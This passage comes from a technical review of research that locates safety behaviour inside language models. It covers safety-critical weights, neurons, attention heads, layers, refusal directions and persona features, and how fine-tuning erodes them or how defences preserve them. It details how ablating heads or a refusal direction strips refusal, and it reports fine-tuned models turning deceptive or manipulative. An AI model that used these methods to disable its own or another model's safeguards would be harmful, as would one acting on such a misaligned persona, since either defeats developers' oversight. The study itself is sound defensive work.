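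This is good evidence that ESI finds weights whose disturbance harms safety, and that the number of disturbed weights doesn't explain the harm. It is weaker evidence that ESI beats the older scores in general, because SNIP and Wanda predict the effect of removing a weight, and the test didn't remove any. Qi, Wu and colleagues also don't report how the disturbed models did on ordinary tasks, so the selected weights may well serve other abilities too, which ESI's definition allows.

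It is unclear which of ESI's two changes matters more. The scores based on gradient size and on SNIP use the same gradient with different scaling, and at 1% they are only five points apart, while ESI is more than 21 points above SNIP. This suggests that the judged safety score matters more than the use of spread, but confirming it would require testing a version with only one of the changes.

The formula also doesn't explain the size of the effect. ESI assumes that safety changes in proportion to the change in each weight, so noise that is as often positive as negative should improve safety about as often as it harms it. In aligned models, the ASR only rose, perhaps because there was little room for improvement. But it also rose in the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, from 55.1% to 78.5%, where it had plenty of room to move in either direction. Almost any disturbance to the high-scoring weights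 seems to harm safety, which can't be inferred from a slope alone.

### Where the high scores lie

Qi, Wu and colleagues added up the scores in each layer of several models. In dense models, which use all their weights for every token, the high scores cluster in the middle layers. Many belong to the value matrices, which determine what information an attention head copies from one token to another, and others belong to the MLP blocks.

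Mixture-of-experts models replace each MLP block with several alternatives, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Mixtral-8x7B, for example, has eight experts per layer and uses about 13 billion of its 47 billion weights for any one token. In these models, the high scores shift to the experts in the late layers.

A developer who learned from a dense model to protect the middle layers could therefore protect the wrong part of a mixture-of-experts model. It is less clear whether the architecture causes the shift, since the models also differ in their training data and methods. The map also shows only each layer's total, which can be high because a few weights matter a lot or because very many matter a little.

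### What removal leaves open

If removing a set of weights stops a model from refusing, at least some of those weights were needed for refusal. The rest may be irrelevant, and removing a different set may work just as well. Orgad and colleagues removed refusal from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two ways, once with the method of Wei and colleagues and once with their own signed scoring, which selects the weights to remove by how strongly they suppress harmful answers. The first method removed about 2,600 times as many weights as the second, yet the resulting models behaved similarly.

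They report that the two sets overlap by only 0.02%. Whether this means that refusal relies on two separate sets of weights depends on how they calculated the overlap. Elsewhere in the paper they use the Jaccard index, the number of shared members divided by the number in either set. For sets of such unequal size, this index could not exceed about 0.04%, so 0.02% would mean that around half of the smaller set lay inside the larger one. If the figure is instead the share of the smaller set, the two sets have almost no weights in common. On either reading, most of the weights in the larger set were not needed for the effect. The selection can also vary with the identification dataset, a possibility Li and colleagues examine for SNIP and Wanda.

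Removal also leaves open whether fine-tuning changes the same weights. The four-weight row shows how the two can come apart. In plain gradient descent, the simplest training method, a weight tends to move further if its input on the training data is larger. Suppose a company fine-tunes on ordinary text and each weight moves by 0.01 times its utility input norm. The possible effect on the layer's output for harmful requests is the movement times the safety input norm:

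| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement during fine-tuning | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Possible effect on safety output | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Set difference selected weight 1 because ordinary text hardly uses it, but this weight also moves least. Freezing it would prevent 0.08 of a possible 0.51. Weight 3 has the largest effect, though it had the lowest safety score in the row because the weight itself is small. Common training methods such as Adam even out the steps. If all four weights moved equally far, weight 1 would account for 36% of the total, still less than weight 3.

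So a selection can pass a removal test and still be a poor choice of what to guard, which may help explain the conflicting results of freezing. Another option is to delete the weights behind harmful answers before fine-tuning. Orgad and colleagues did this, then fine-tuned the models on Dolly, the set of ordinary instructions. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.036, compared with 0.300 for a copy that had kept those weights. The benefit was much smaller for Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 0.153, compared with 0.224. Training on 30 harmful examples largely brought the harmful answers back. The pruned models also refused too many requests, including harmless questions about personal finance.

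In another experiment, they fine-tuned models on narrow bad advice, such as risky financial tips, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated topics as well. They scored the original model's weights on the fine-tuned model's answers, removed the highest-scoring ones from the original, and repeated the fine-tuning. The models still learned to give the bad advice but misbehaved less on other topics, and removing random weights did not have this effect. Removing weights chosen with one kind of bad advice often helped against another kind too. Where it doesn't, a developer would have to train each model twice, first to find the weights and then to produce the model to be deployed.

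## Finding neurons, attention heads and layers

Llama-2-7b has only 352,256 MLP neurons, 1,024 attention heads and 32 layers. These larger parts are easier to test than single weights, and researchers can observe their activity while the model handles a harmful request. Several groups have therefore used this activity to select neurons, heads or layers, but they disagree about where in the model safety is located.

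### Neurons that change during alignment

An early search dates from 2024 and used models that are now old. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, took the base versions of Llama-2-7b, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They fine-tuned each on ordinary conversations, then aligned it with DPO on preferences for harmless answers. To find the neurons behind the second step, they had the model read the same prompts and answers before and after DPO and gave each MLP neuron a score:

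change score = root mean square of (activity before DPO − activity after DPO), over all answer tokens

They tested the top neurons with a form of activation patching that covers whole answers. At each token, they ran the aligned model on the text so far, copied these neurons' activations into the unaligned model, and used that model to generate the next token.

The researchers calculated that copying the top 20,000 neurons (2.9% to 5.7% of the total, depending on the model) restored about 90% of the aligned model's safety. For Llama-2, the score from a model that rates safer answers lower fell from −2.4 to −12.0, compared with −11.8 for the fully aligned model. Copying random neurons, with the same number in every layer, had no effect. The result was weaker on HarmBench, where copying the top neurons closed between 71% and 82% of the gap between the two models.

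The experiment shows that a few percent of MLP neurons account for most of the difference between the two models. It can't show that MLP neurons matter more than attention, because Chen and colleagues used a training method that only learns a multiplier for each MLP neuron's activity. The models are otherwise identical, so copying every MLP neuron would have to reproduce the aligned model exactly.

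These neurons also affect helpfulness. When Chen and colleagues repeated the procedure with preferences for helpful answers, about 15,000 of the neurons it selected were the same. They then copied the shared neurons' activity from the model trained for helpfulness into the Llama-2 trained for safety. This raised its helpfulness score by 9.3 points and its harmfulness score by 9.7. Copying in the other direction made the helpful model safer but less helpful. The same neurons support both goals, but each goal requires different activity from them, so a list of neurons does not fully describe what a developer would have to preserve.

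### Neurons that harmful prompts depend on

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, need only one model. They use "neuron" in its broad sense, for any row or column of a weight matrix, and measure how far switching one off moves the layer's output h:

importance of neuron N for prompt x = ‖h(x) without N − h(x)‖

A neuron qualifies if its importance exceeds a threshold for every harmful prompt in the set. Switching off about 0.5% of all neurons this way nearly eliminated refusal:

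| Model | ASR, intact | ASR, random neurons off | ASR, safety neurons off | Accuracy, intact → safety neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 4.2% | 6.0% | 87.2% | 36.5% → 34.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 19.0% | 21.9% | 82.8% | 70.6% → 67.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36.7% | 38.6% | 86.5% | 51.4% → 50.3% |

The ASR here comes from keyword matching, but the accuracy scores on exam questions and school mathematics suggest that the models still worked. This is a little surprising because the selection rule uses no harmless prompts, so one would expect it to pick up neurons used in processing every English sentence.

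In Llama-2-7b-Chat, 77% of the selected neurons were in the attention blocks. To save time, Zhao and colleagues approximate the importance of attention neurons by the change in the attention pattern, and that of MLP neurons by the change in the output vector. These quantities have different scales, so the 77% figure depends partly on where the threshold falls on each.

The evidence on depth is stronger. Switching off the selected neurons in the first ten layers was enough to break refusal almost completely in Llama-2 and Mistral, while Llama-3 required the first 16. When the researchers started from the last layer instead, they had to switch off nearly all of the selected neurons for the same effect.

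Zhao and colleagues also repeated the selection in five languages. Two languages usually shared less than 30% of their safety neurons, and they conclude that safety does not transfer between languages. But two random selections of 0.5% of neurons would share only about 0.5% of their members, so even a 10% overlap would be far above chance. Work from 2026 focuses on the shared neurons. *Safety Kernel* (2026) keeps only the safety neurons shared by all the tested languages, and *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) improves refusal in other languages by training the English safety neurons and freezing everything else. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) links safety neurons in neighbouring layers into pathways, and finds that masking a pathway raises the ASR much more than masking a random one of the same size.

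### Training only the selected neurons

Some researchers train safety neurons to make models safer. Zhao and colleagues trained only the safety neurons they had found, on 50 refusals, and the average ASR of Llama-3-8B-Instruct under several attacks fell from 65.5% to 2.0%. In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this method with a different set of jailbreak prompts, and the average ASR across ten models rose from 44.5% to 50.4%.

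The same paper's method, NeST, trains a probe on each layer's MLP activity to tell harmful prompts from benign ones. It keeps the neurons whose probe weights are positive and more than three standard deviations above the layer's mean. It then groups neurons that respond to similar prompts and trains one change for each group to share. On the same ten models, NeST lowered the average attack success rate to 1.1% while training about 400,000 parameters per model. Full fine-tuning reached 1.0% and LoRA 7.6%.

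The selection was fairly stable. Repeating it with a different random seed gave sets with an average Jaccard index of 76.8%, and using a different collection of harmful prompts gave 90.2%. But Behrouzi and colleagues used the same reasoning questions as benign prompts throughout. A probe could separate these from requests for bombs or malware by subject or style, and it would find the same neurons every time. The low rate of unnecessary refusals, 0.9%, was also measured on this collection of reasoning questions, which is an easy test.

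*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a control experiment that tests whether the choice of neurons matters for this kind of training or whether any small set would do. The experiments use models that read both images and text, in ten languages. Each MLP neuron's score is its average activity multiplied by the size of the vector it adds to the residual stream. The method selects the top 3% of neurons in each layer for harmful inputs, then removes those that also rank in the top 3% for benign inputs.

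For Qwen3-VL-8B, they report these average attack success rates:

| Treatment | Harm mainly in the image | Harm mainly in the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 19.6% |
| Mask random neurons | 26.1% | 20.7% |
| Mask safety neurons | 51.2% | 58.4% |
| Train random neurons | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| Train safety neurons | 6.2% | 5.5% |

Masking clearly separates the safety neurons from random ones, but training hardly does, since training random neurons delivered 94% of the improvement on image risks and 87% on text risks. These results contradict Shi and colleagues' claim that the safety neurons are irreplaceable targets for training. The low ASR that NeST achieves is therefore weak evidence that its probe found anything special. Fine-tuning that erodes safety is also training, so if almost any neurons can learn to refuse, neurons outside the selected set may be able to learn to comply even when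 the selected ones are protected.

### Attention heads

In 2024, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, ablated each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7b-Chat. They score a head on a harmful request by how much its removal changes the probabilities of the next token:

Ships = KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the head

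An aligned model nearly always begins such an answer with a refusal, so a large change probably means a shift towards compliance. Removing the top-scoring head for each request, which holds about 0.006% of the model's weights, raised the ASR from 4% to 64%. In Vicuna-7b, a chat model built on the same base, the ASR rose from 27% to 55%.

To find heads that matter across many requests, the researchers measured how far removing each head rotates the main directions of the final layer's activity. They then built a group by adding one head at a time. Removing groups of about three heads did the most damage to safety. Removing more produced nonsense, which the researchers counted as a failed attack under a stricter rule than keyword matching. Most of the heads had almost no effect when removed alone.

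The result depends heavily on how a head is removed. One method makes the head attend equally to all earlier tokens, so that it passes on an average of the text instead of giving some words more weight. The other shrinks the head's output to almost nothing. In Llama-2-7b-Chat, the two methods produced top-ten lists with hardly any heads in common. Removing the heads selected across many requests raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 58 to 72 percentage points with equal attention, but by at most three points with shrinking.

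Zhou and colleagues infer that the important heads extract information about harm, and suggest that redundancy may hide the effect of shrinking. But a head that attends equally to everything still writes a vector into the residual stream, and this unfamiliar vector may disrupt refusal. If so, the heads found in the experiment can interfere with refusal, but refusal may not depend on them.

A follow-up, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, scores heads by what they write. It uses the refusal direction r, the difference between average activity on harmful and on harmless prompts. If O is a head's output at the last token of the prompt, then

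score = |O · r| / ‖r‖

which is the length of the output along r. For 50 harmful requests, the researchers masked the top heads in two Llama and two Qwen models. With 50 heads masked, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave step-by-step instructions for poisoning someone's food. The damage has a ceiling, because masking around 200 heads left the models too incoherent to judge. In the older Qwen model, the number of vague replies had already begun to grow at 100.

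Huang and colleagues regard this concentration as a weakness and try to spread safety across more heads. They train the model on its own refusals while switching off each head at random half of the time, so that refusing doesn't depend on a small group of heads. Every head stays on for ordinary instructions. After this training, masking the top heads did less damage, and the success rate of one adaptive jailbreak fell from 100% on all four models to at most 4%. Refusals of harmless requests barely changed. Repeating the extra refusal training with all heads on would show how much the random switching contributes.

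If many heads can each support refusal, losing a few matters less, but selection is harder because a developer who wants to freeze the responsible heads has to freeze more of them. The tests covered masking and jailbreaks, so it is still unknown whether such a model also withstands fine-tuning.

*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) uses a stricter design for vision-language models. It ranks heads on half of the input pairs and tests the top 20 on the other half by blocking the final token's attention to the text that follows the hazardous evidence. In all three models, this removed much more of the difference in the safety verdict than blocking 20 random heads from the same layers. For text, the top-20 lists from the two halves had 17, 18 and 11 heads in common in the three models.

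### Layers

In a 2025 ICLR paper on "safety layers", researchers selected a band of layers. They compared the model's internal vectors for pairs of ordinary prompts with those for pairs of one ordinary and one harmful prompt. Both kinds of pair are about equally similar in the early layers, but the mixed pairs begin to diverge in the middle layers. The layers where the gap between the two kinds of pair widens form a first estimate of the band. The researchers adjusted its edges by slightly scaling the weights of candidate layers and counting how many harmless but suspicious-sounding requests the model refused. They then froze the band during fine-tuning. A later attempt to reproduce safety layers failed.

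Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, turn the second step into a search for a single layer. They strengthen and weaken each layer's weights by a fraction α, either 10% or 20%, and compute

sensitivity = (refusals when strengthened − refusals when weakened) / α

The larger of the two results is kept. If a layer produced 60 refusals when strengthened by 10% and 40 when weakened by 10%, its sensitivity would be 200. The most sensitive layer was 13 in Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 18 in Qwen2.5-7B. The search began at layer 11 because earlier layers were assumed to lack safety awareness, so it provides no evidence for that assumption.

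Li and colleagues don't protect this layer. They use it to sort training data before fine-tuning. At that layer, they compare each example with the average for harmful requests that receive harmful answers and with the average for the same requests that receive refusals. An example that lies closer to the harmful answers gets a higher score. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 Alpaca examples, the ASR on HarmBench depended strongly on the score:

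| Training examples | ASR |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.5% |
| 1,000 with the lowest scores | 0% |
| 1,000 at random | 18.5% |
| 1,000 with the highest scores | 39.0% |

When the sorting was repeated for Llama-3-8B with every layer from 11 to 31, the examples identified using layer 13 were the most damaging. This is a useful check on the sensitivity test because that test involved no fine-tuning.

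Filtering helps less in practice. For Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on code, the attack success rate on one set of harmful requests was 14.5% with random filtering and 10.25% when Li and colleagues removed the high-scoring examples. For the same model fine-tuned on mathematics, it was 14.5% either way. Specialised data probably contain few examples that resemble harmful answers, and the remaining erosion must come from the other examples.

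### Attention or MLP, early or late

Put side by side, the claims look incompatible:

| Study | What it could select | Causal test | Where it found safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | MLP neurons | Copy activity from the aligned model | Mostly deep layers; first and last layers in Gemma |
| Zhao and colleagues | Rows and columns of all matrices | Switch off | Mostly attention, first 10 to 16 layers |
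| Zhou and colleagues | Attention heads | Equal attention, or shrunken output | Early layers; the top head in Llama-2 is in layer 2 |
| Huang and colleagues | Attention heads | Mask the output | Middle and later layers, such as 12 and 16 |
| Li and colleagues | Whole layers from 11 onwards | Scale the weights | Layer 13 or 18 |
| Shi and colleagues | MLP neurons | Mask | Layers 20 to 30 |

The map of single weights drawn with Expected Safety Impact adds another answer, the middle layers of dense models.

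Differences between models explain some of this disagreement. Even within one study, Gemma's pattern differs from that of Llama-2 and Mistral. But the first four studies in the table all examined a version of Llama-2-7b and still found four different locations, so most of the disagreement must come from the methods.

Part of it comes from how the studies were designed, because most could select only one kind of component. In the table, only Zhao and colleagues selected from attention and MLP neurons together, and they measured the two on different scales.

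The scores also favour different depths. A head in layer 2 can pick out the word "bomb", and later computation may depend on that, but the head is unlikely to write much along the refusal direction before the model has processed the request. It would score high on Zhou and colleagues' measure, which tracks the effect on the model's final output, and low on Huang and colleagues', which measures only what the head writes. The change score tends to favour later neurons. If alignment alters a neuron in layer 5, every later layer receives a different input, so the activity of late neurons can change a lot even if training barely touched them. Patching late neurons doesn't fully correct for this, just as Guo and colleagues' last-layer patch couldn't locate the damage.

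The choice of prompts and token positions also affects what a method finds. NeST measures activity in the prompt, where the model detects harm, while Chen and colleagues measure it in the answer, where the model refuses or complies. When they tried prompt tokens instead, the neurons they found worked less consistently. Zhao and colleagues use only harmful prompts, whereas Shi and colleagues subtract whatever benign inputs also activate.

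Switching a part off, or ablation, tests whether the part is necessary, while copying activity in tests whether it is sufficient. Even two kinds of ablation can give different results, as Zhou and colleagues found within a single model.

Many of the findings could therefore be true together. Early heads may detect the dangerous words, middle layers may turn that signal into a tendency to refuse, and late neurons may determine the wording. No study in the table traced a single request through all of these steps, so this is only a plausible interpretation.

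When Zhou and colleagues replaced all the attention weights of an aligned model with those of its base model, the model stayed nearly as safe as before. The attention that refusal relies on seems to come mostly from pretraining, and alignment seems to have made its important changes elsewhere. This fits with Chen and colleagues' success in aligning models through MLP neurons alone. But attention still needs protection, because in the lockstep-patching experiments of Lee and colleagues, fine-tuning changed only the attention weights, and refusal disappeared.

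## Directions for refusal and character

Attention heads and MLP neurons both add their output to the residual stream, so researchers can study the stream without choosing between them. They look for a direction, a fixed combination of the stream's entries, along which refused and answered prompts differ.

### Computing a direction

To compute a refusal direction, a researcher runs the model on harmful and harmless prompts, records the vector at one layer and one token position, averages each group and subtracts:

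r = (average over harmful prompts) − (average over harmless prompts)

Real vectors have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the steps:

| Prompt | Activity x | Projection onto r |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | (5, 4) | 6.4 |
| Harmful 2 | (7, 6) | 9.2 |
| Harmless 1 | (1, 3) | 2.6 |
| Harmless 2 | (3, 1) | 3.0 |

The averages are (6, 5) and (2, 2), so r = (4, 3). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives the unit vector r̂ = (0.8, 0.6). The projection r̂ · x measures how far a prompt's activity extends along this direction. For the first harmful prompt, it is 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4.

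Ablating the direction means subtracting x's projection onto it, which gives x − (r̂ · x) r̂. This turns (5, 4) into (−0.12, 0.16) and leaves no component along r. Adding r to the first harmless prompt turns (1, 3) into (5, 6), with a projection of 7.6. If the direction controls refusal, the model should now answer the harmful prompt and refuse the harmless one.

These tests are essential because the subtraction picks up anything that differs between the two groups, including topic and phrasing. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, introduced the refusal direction. They computed candidates from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at each formatting token after the instruction. They kept the candidate that best stopped refusals when ablated and caused them when added, with little other change in behaviour.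 They found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models. When they added the direction, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying it "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

### More than one direction

Later work found more than one refusal vector per model, so there is more to protect than a single vector. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) trained a random vector until ablating it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. They extended this method to cones of directions, in which any mixture of the basic directions in non-negative proportions also controls refusal.

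Ablating a trained direction also does less harm to the model's other abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, it lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, from 61.1 to 56.7, while ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered it to 52.8. Part of the difference-in-means direction therefore seems to affect something other than refusal.

Counting separate mechanisms is harder than counting directions at right angles, because ablating one direction can also reduce activity along another. This happens when a later layer reads the first direction and writes to the second. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore call two directions independent only if ablating either one does not change activity along the other, and they still found several independent directions.

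Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of non-compliance, including refusing to help with crime, asking for missing information and declining to claim a human body. Pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. Yet adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same way. The overlap between directions may partly explain this, since at a similarity of 0.5, moving the activity 10 units along one direction also moves it 5 units along the other.

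Ablation separated the kinds of refusal better. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities. Joad and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activity vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They found that the kinds of refusal shared a core of features, while other features were specific to a style or subject.

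The experiments with the added question about harm showed that models represent harmfulness along a different direction from refusal. Zhao and colleagues report that the harmfulness direction varies more between categories of harm than the refusal direction does. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found that the two directions are most alike around layer 12 and nearly at right angles in the late layers, where a request can register as harmful without pushing the model towards refusal. Their method, HARC, trains the model to activate both directions together. It cut the average attack success rate (ASR) under jailbreaks by a factor of 4.7, though they designed it to defend against harmful prompts rather than fine-tuning.

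### Drift during fine-tuning

HARC recomputes its directions at intervals because they become outdated during training. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025) measured this drift during ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers trained chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B with LoRA, making ten passes over 6,659 reasoning examples and 10,000 Alpaca examples. At several checkpoints, they recomputed the refusal direction and measured its cosine similarity to the original. The direction moved in all three models, most sharply during the first pass. The drift grew with depth in the Llama models and was largest in the middle layers of Qwen2.

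This kind of drift can occur without any change in how the model represents harmful prompts. In the two-number example, suppose fine-tuning moves the harmless average from (2, 2) to (2, 5) and leaves the harmful average unchanged. The new direction is (4, 0), and its cosine similarity to the old one is 0.8. Training on ordinary instructions could easily have this effect, so drift alone is weak evidence that a model has begun to treat harmful requests differently.

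Du and colleagues therefore tried to prevent the drift and see whether safety improved. Their method, ProCon, adds a penalty to training:

- z = r̂ · x, the projection of a response token's activity onto the original refusal direction at one layer
- penalty = sum of |z now − z before training| over all layers and response tokens, averaged over the training examples
- total loss = ordinary loss + α × penalty

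With α at 0.1 or 0.2, the models learned the new task as well as before. With α at 1 or 2, they were safer but learned less. Because the drift is sharpest early in training, the improved version applies the strong penalty during a warm-up and then trains without a penalty. The warm-up took about four passes for the Llama models and sixteen for Qwen2.

Each cell below gives the ASR, averaged over two sets of plain harmful requests and four jailbreaks, followed by accuracy on the reasoning task:

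| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% / 41.6% | 5.7% / 73.6% | 18.9% / 63.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% / 66.0% | 71.3% / 76.6% | 69.1% / 75.0% |
| Light penalty throughout | 28.8% / 66.2% | 62.7% / 76.4% | 36.3% / 74.8% |
| Strong penalty in warm-up only | 20.5% / 66.4% | 37.9% / 77.0% | 33.5% / 75.6% |
| Warm-up plus 1,000 safety examples | 12.9% / 67.0% | 9.2% / 76.2% | 17.6% / 76.0% |

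The warm-up version cut the attack success rate by roughly half or more in every model, without reducing task performance. When Llama-2's training data included 100 harmful examples, it lowered the rate from 67.1% to 39.8%, or to 15.2% with the safety examples. The refusal direction also stayed closer to its original position.

It is less certain how much of this improvement depends on the refusal direction. The safety examples alone brought Llama-2 down to 35.3% in the benign experiment, but there is no such figure for the other two models. There is also no comparison with a penalty on a random direction. Any penalty that holds activity in place might limit erosion, so the improvement could have little to do with refusal in particular.

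The penalty also acts only on the training examples, which are mostly harmless, so it can hold their projections steady while the activity on harmful prompts changes. Du and colleagues added the safety examples partly for this reason, and these examples made the largest difference in Llama-3.

### Putting the original direction back

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, let the erosion happen and repair the model afterwards. Their method, SPECTRA, takes the refusal direction r from the original aligned model and edits a weight matrix W in the fine-tuned one:

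W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W

As in ActSVD, Π keeps the part of the layer's output that lies along its main directions on harmful prompts. The edit changes the layer's output from h to h + βr, where β = α (r · Πh). This strengthens the layer's existing output along r, more so for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, but it could not restore a signal that had disappeared completely.

Before settling on this version, Chhabra and colleagues compared directions and layers, using a simpler edit without Π. The refusal direction that worked best in the original Llama-2-7b-Chat came from layer 14, and in a copy fine-tuned on medical data it came from layer 13. The table shows the ASR of the medical copy under attack with optimised suffixes, which was 31% before any edit:

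| Direction strengthened | At layer 13 | At layer 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's | 4% | 20% |
| Fine-tuned model's | 25% | 27% |
| Difference between the two | 4% | 18% |

The original direction worked best at the layer where the fine-tuned model's own direction was found. The difference worked equally well against suffixes, but it raised the attack success rate on plain requests from 0% to 3%.

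However, the two directions in this comparison came from different token positions as well as different models. The original model's direction came from the last token of the prompt, and the fine-tuned model's came from four tokens earlier. Chhabra and colleagues attribute the advantage to how selectively the edit acts on harmful prompts at the last token. A direction taken from the fine-tuned model at that token might have worked just as well, in which case the original model's direction would be unnecessary.

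The full method helped two fine-tuned Gemma 2 models most. For the finance model, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 66% to 1% under suffix attacks, from 21% to 0% on plain requests, and from 71.8% to 7.0% on harmful requests about finance. Its accuracy on BoolQ's yes/no questions dropped from 91% to 86%, and its refusals of ordinary Alpaca instructions rose by 1.3 percentage points. The gains for Llama-2 were smaller. In a copy trained on law, the ASR under suffix attacks fell only from 66% to 43%.

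All three Llama-2 copies already refused every plain request in the general test before the repair. SPECTRA mainly made them more resistant to jailbreaks and to harmful requests in their own field. Chhabra and colleagues compare the repaired models with the fine-tuned ones, not the originals, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement restores safety lost in fine-tuning.

### Refusal that survives the loss of a direction

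Models have several refusal directions, yet ablating one is often enough to stop them refusing. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, train models so that the remaining directions can take over. Their method repeats three steps ten times:

1. Find a direction whose removal disables refusal, using the gradient method of Wollschläger and colleagues.
2. Ablate it at every layer, together with all the directions from earlier rounds.
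3. Train the model to refuse harmful prompts in this state, while keeping its answers to harmless prompts close to the original's.

Across five models and six jailbreaks, the average attack success rate after this training was 1.6%. With the best rival method it was 2.1%, a difference that could be due to chance, but the models complied with fewer harmless requests (77.6%, compared with 88.5% after this training).

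Ablating all ten directions in Llama-3-8B raised the attack success rate (ASR) on plain harmful requests only from 0% to 1%. The same ablation raised it to 97% in a version trained with only the latest direction ablated in each round. So finding ten directions is not enough, and the training also has to accumulate the ablations across rounds.

The ten directions probably correspond to fewer than ten mechanisms, though. Only five clearly increased refusal when added to harmless prompts, and the last five found were almost inactive on harmful ones. The model still refused without any of the ten, so it must also refuse in some way they don't capture. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may produce nonlinear mechanisms.

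Ablating a newly computed direction did more damage than ablating the ten old ones. It gave an ASR of 17% in Llama-3-8B, compared with 93% before the extra training. The same model remained very vulnerable when the researchers supplied the opening words of a compliant answer, with an ASR between 83.5% and 87.5%. This is a bad sign for protection against erosion, because harmful fine-tuning changes the probabilities of those opening words most. Fine-tuning can also weaken several refusal mechanisms at once, unlike a jailbreak that suppresses only one or two.

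### The assistant's character

The same techniques apply to behaviour that refusal tests miss, such as flattery, deception and malice. Anthropic's persona vectors (2025) apply the difference-in-means method to character traits. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes the steps and reuses them for sycophancy and hallucination. One system prompt encourages the trait, and another simply asks the model to be helpful. The researchers keep the responses that show the intended behaviour, average the activations for each group at every layer, and subtract one average from the other. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work of this kind showed that post-training can shift a model's character along such directions, often in unexpected ways.

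To find a persona vector, researchers must first name the trait. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead starts from what training changed. It concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad examples begins to misbehave on unrelated subjects. The researchers ran a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activity before and after such training. They first selected the features whose activity differed most between the two models, according to Dupre la Tour and Mossing's *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025).

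The feature that controlled the misbehaviour most strongly was one the researchers named the "toxic persona". In pretraining text, it responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Its activity can predict whether a model will show emergent misalignment. The comparison needs a model that has already begun to change, so the feature's activity could warn of misalignment at checkpoints during training, but not before training starts.

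Misaligned models also show weaker activity in features tied to the assistant's character. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, the feature whose activity fell most, relative to control models, was an "assistant persona" linked to answering questions and giving advice. Strengthening it brought the misalignment score below 1%. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in four open models, where harmful training strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm and weakened features for safety and the assistant's identity. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models almost to normal.

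A developer who protected only refusal might therefore miss the loss of the assistant's character. These experiments steer a model after training has changed it, and OpenAI's other remedy, further fine-tuning on a few hundred benign examples, also comes after that training. The steering experiments are evidence that the features control the behaviour, but they don't establish that holding a feature steady during training would prevent the harm, since training might produce the same behaviour through other features.

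Lu and colleagues looked for a direction that represents the assistant's character as a whole. They had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. The Assistant Axis is the average for the model's default behaviour minus the average over the roles. Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on other identities. In Gemma 2 27B, the main differences between roles were nearly identical in the base and aligned models, so alignment seems to place the model within a space of characters that pretraining created.

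The position can shift within a single conversation. Talks with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, moved models away from the assistant end, and some of their answers became harmful. To prevent this, Lu and colleagues set a minimum τ for the projection z onto the axis. If z falls below τ, they add the missing amount:

x′ = x + (τ − z) â

where â is the axis scaled to length 1. This reduced harmful and bizarre answers without degrading the models' abilities. It works while the model runs and leaves the weights alone, so whoever runs the model has to keep it switched on.

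The minimum also has to suit the model's normal activity. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds set in English do not carry over to other languages. Fine-tuning might similarly make a threshold obsolete. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open models with persona vectors, leaves open whether its map of traits still holds after fine-tuning.

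### From activity back to weights

Developers cannot freeze a direction the way they freeze a weight, because the model recomputes the activity along it for every prompt. Changes to any earlier weights can weaken that activity.

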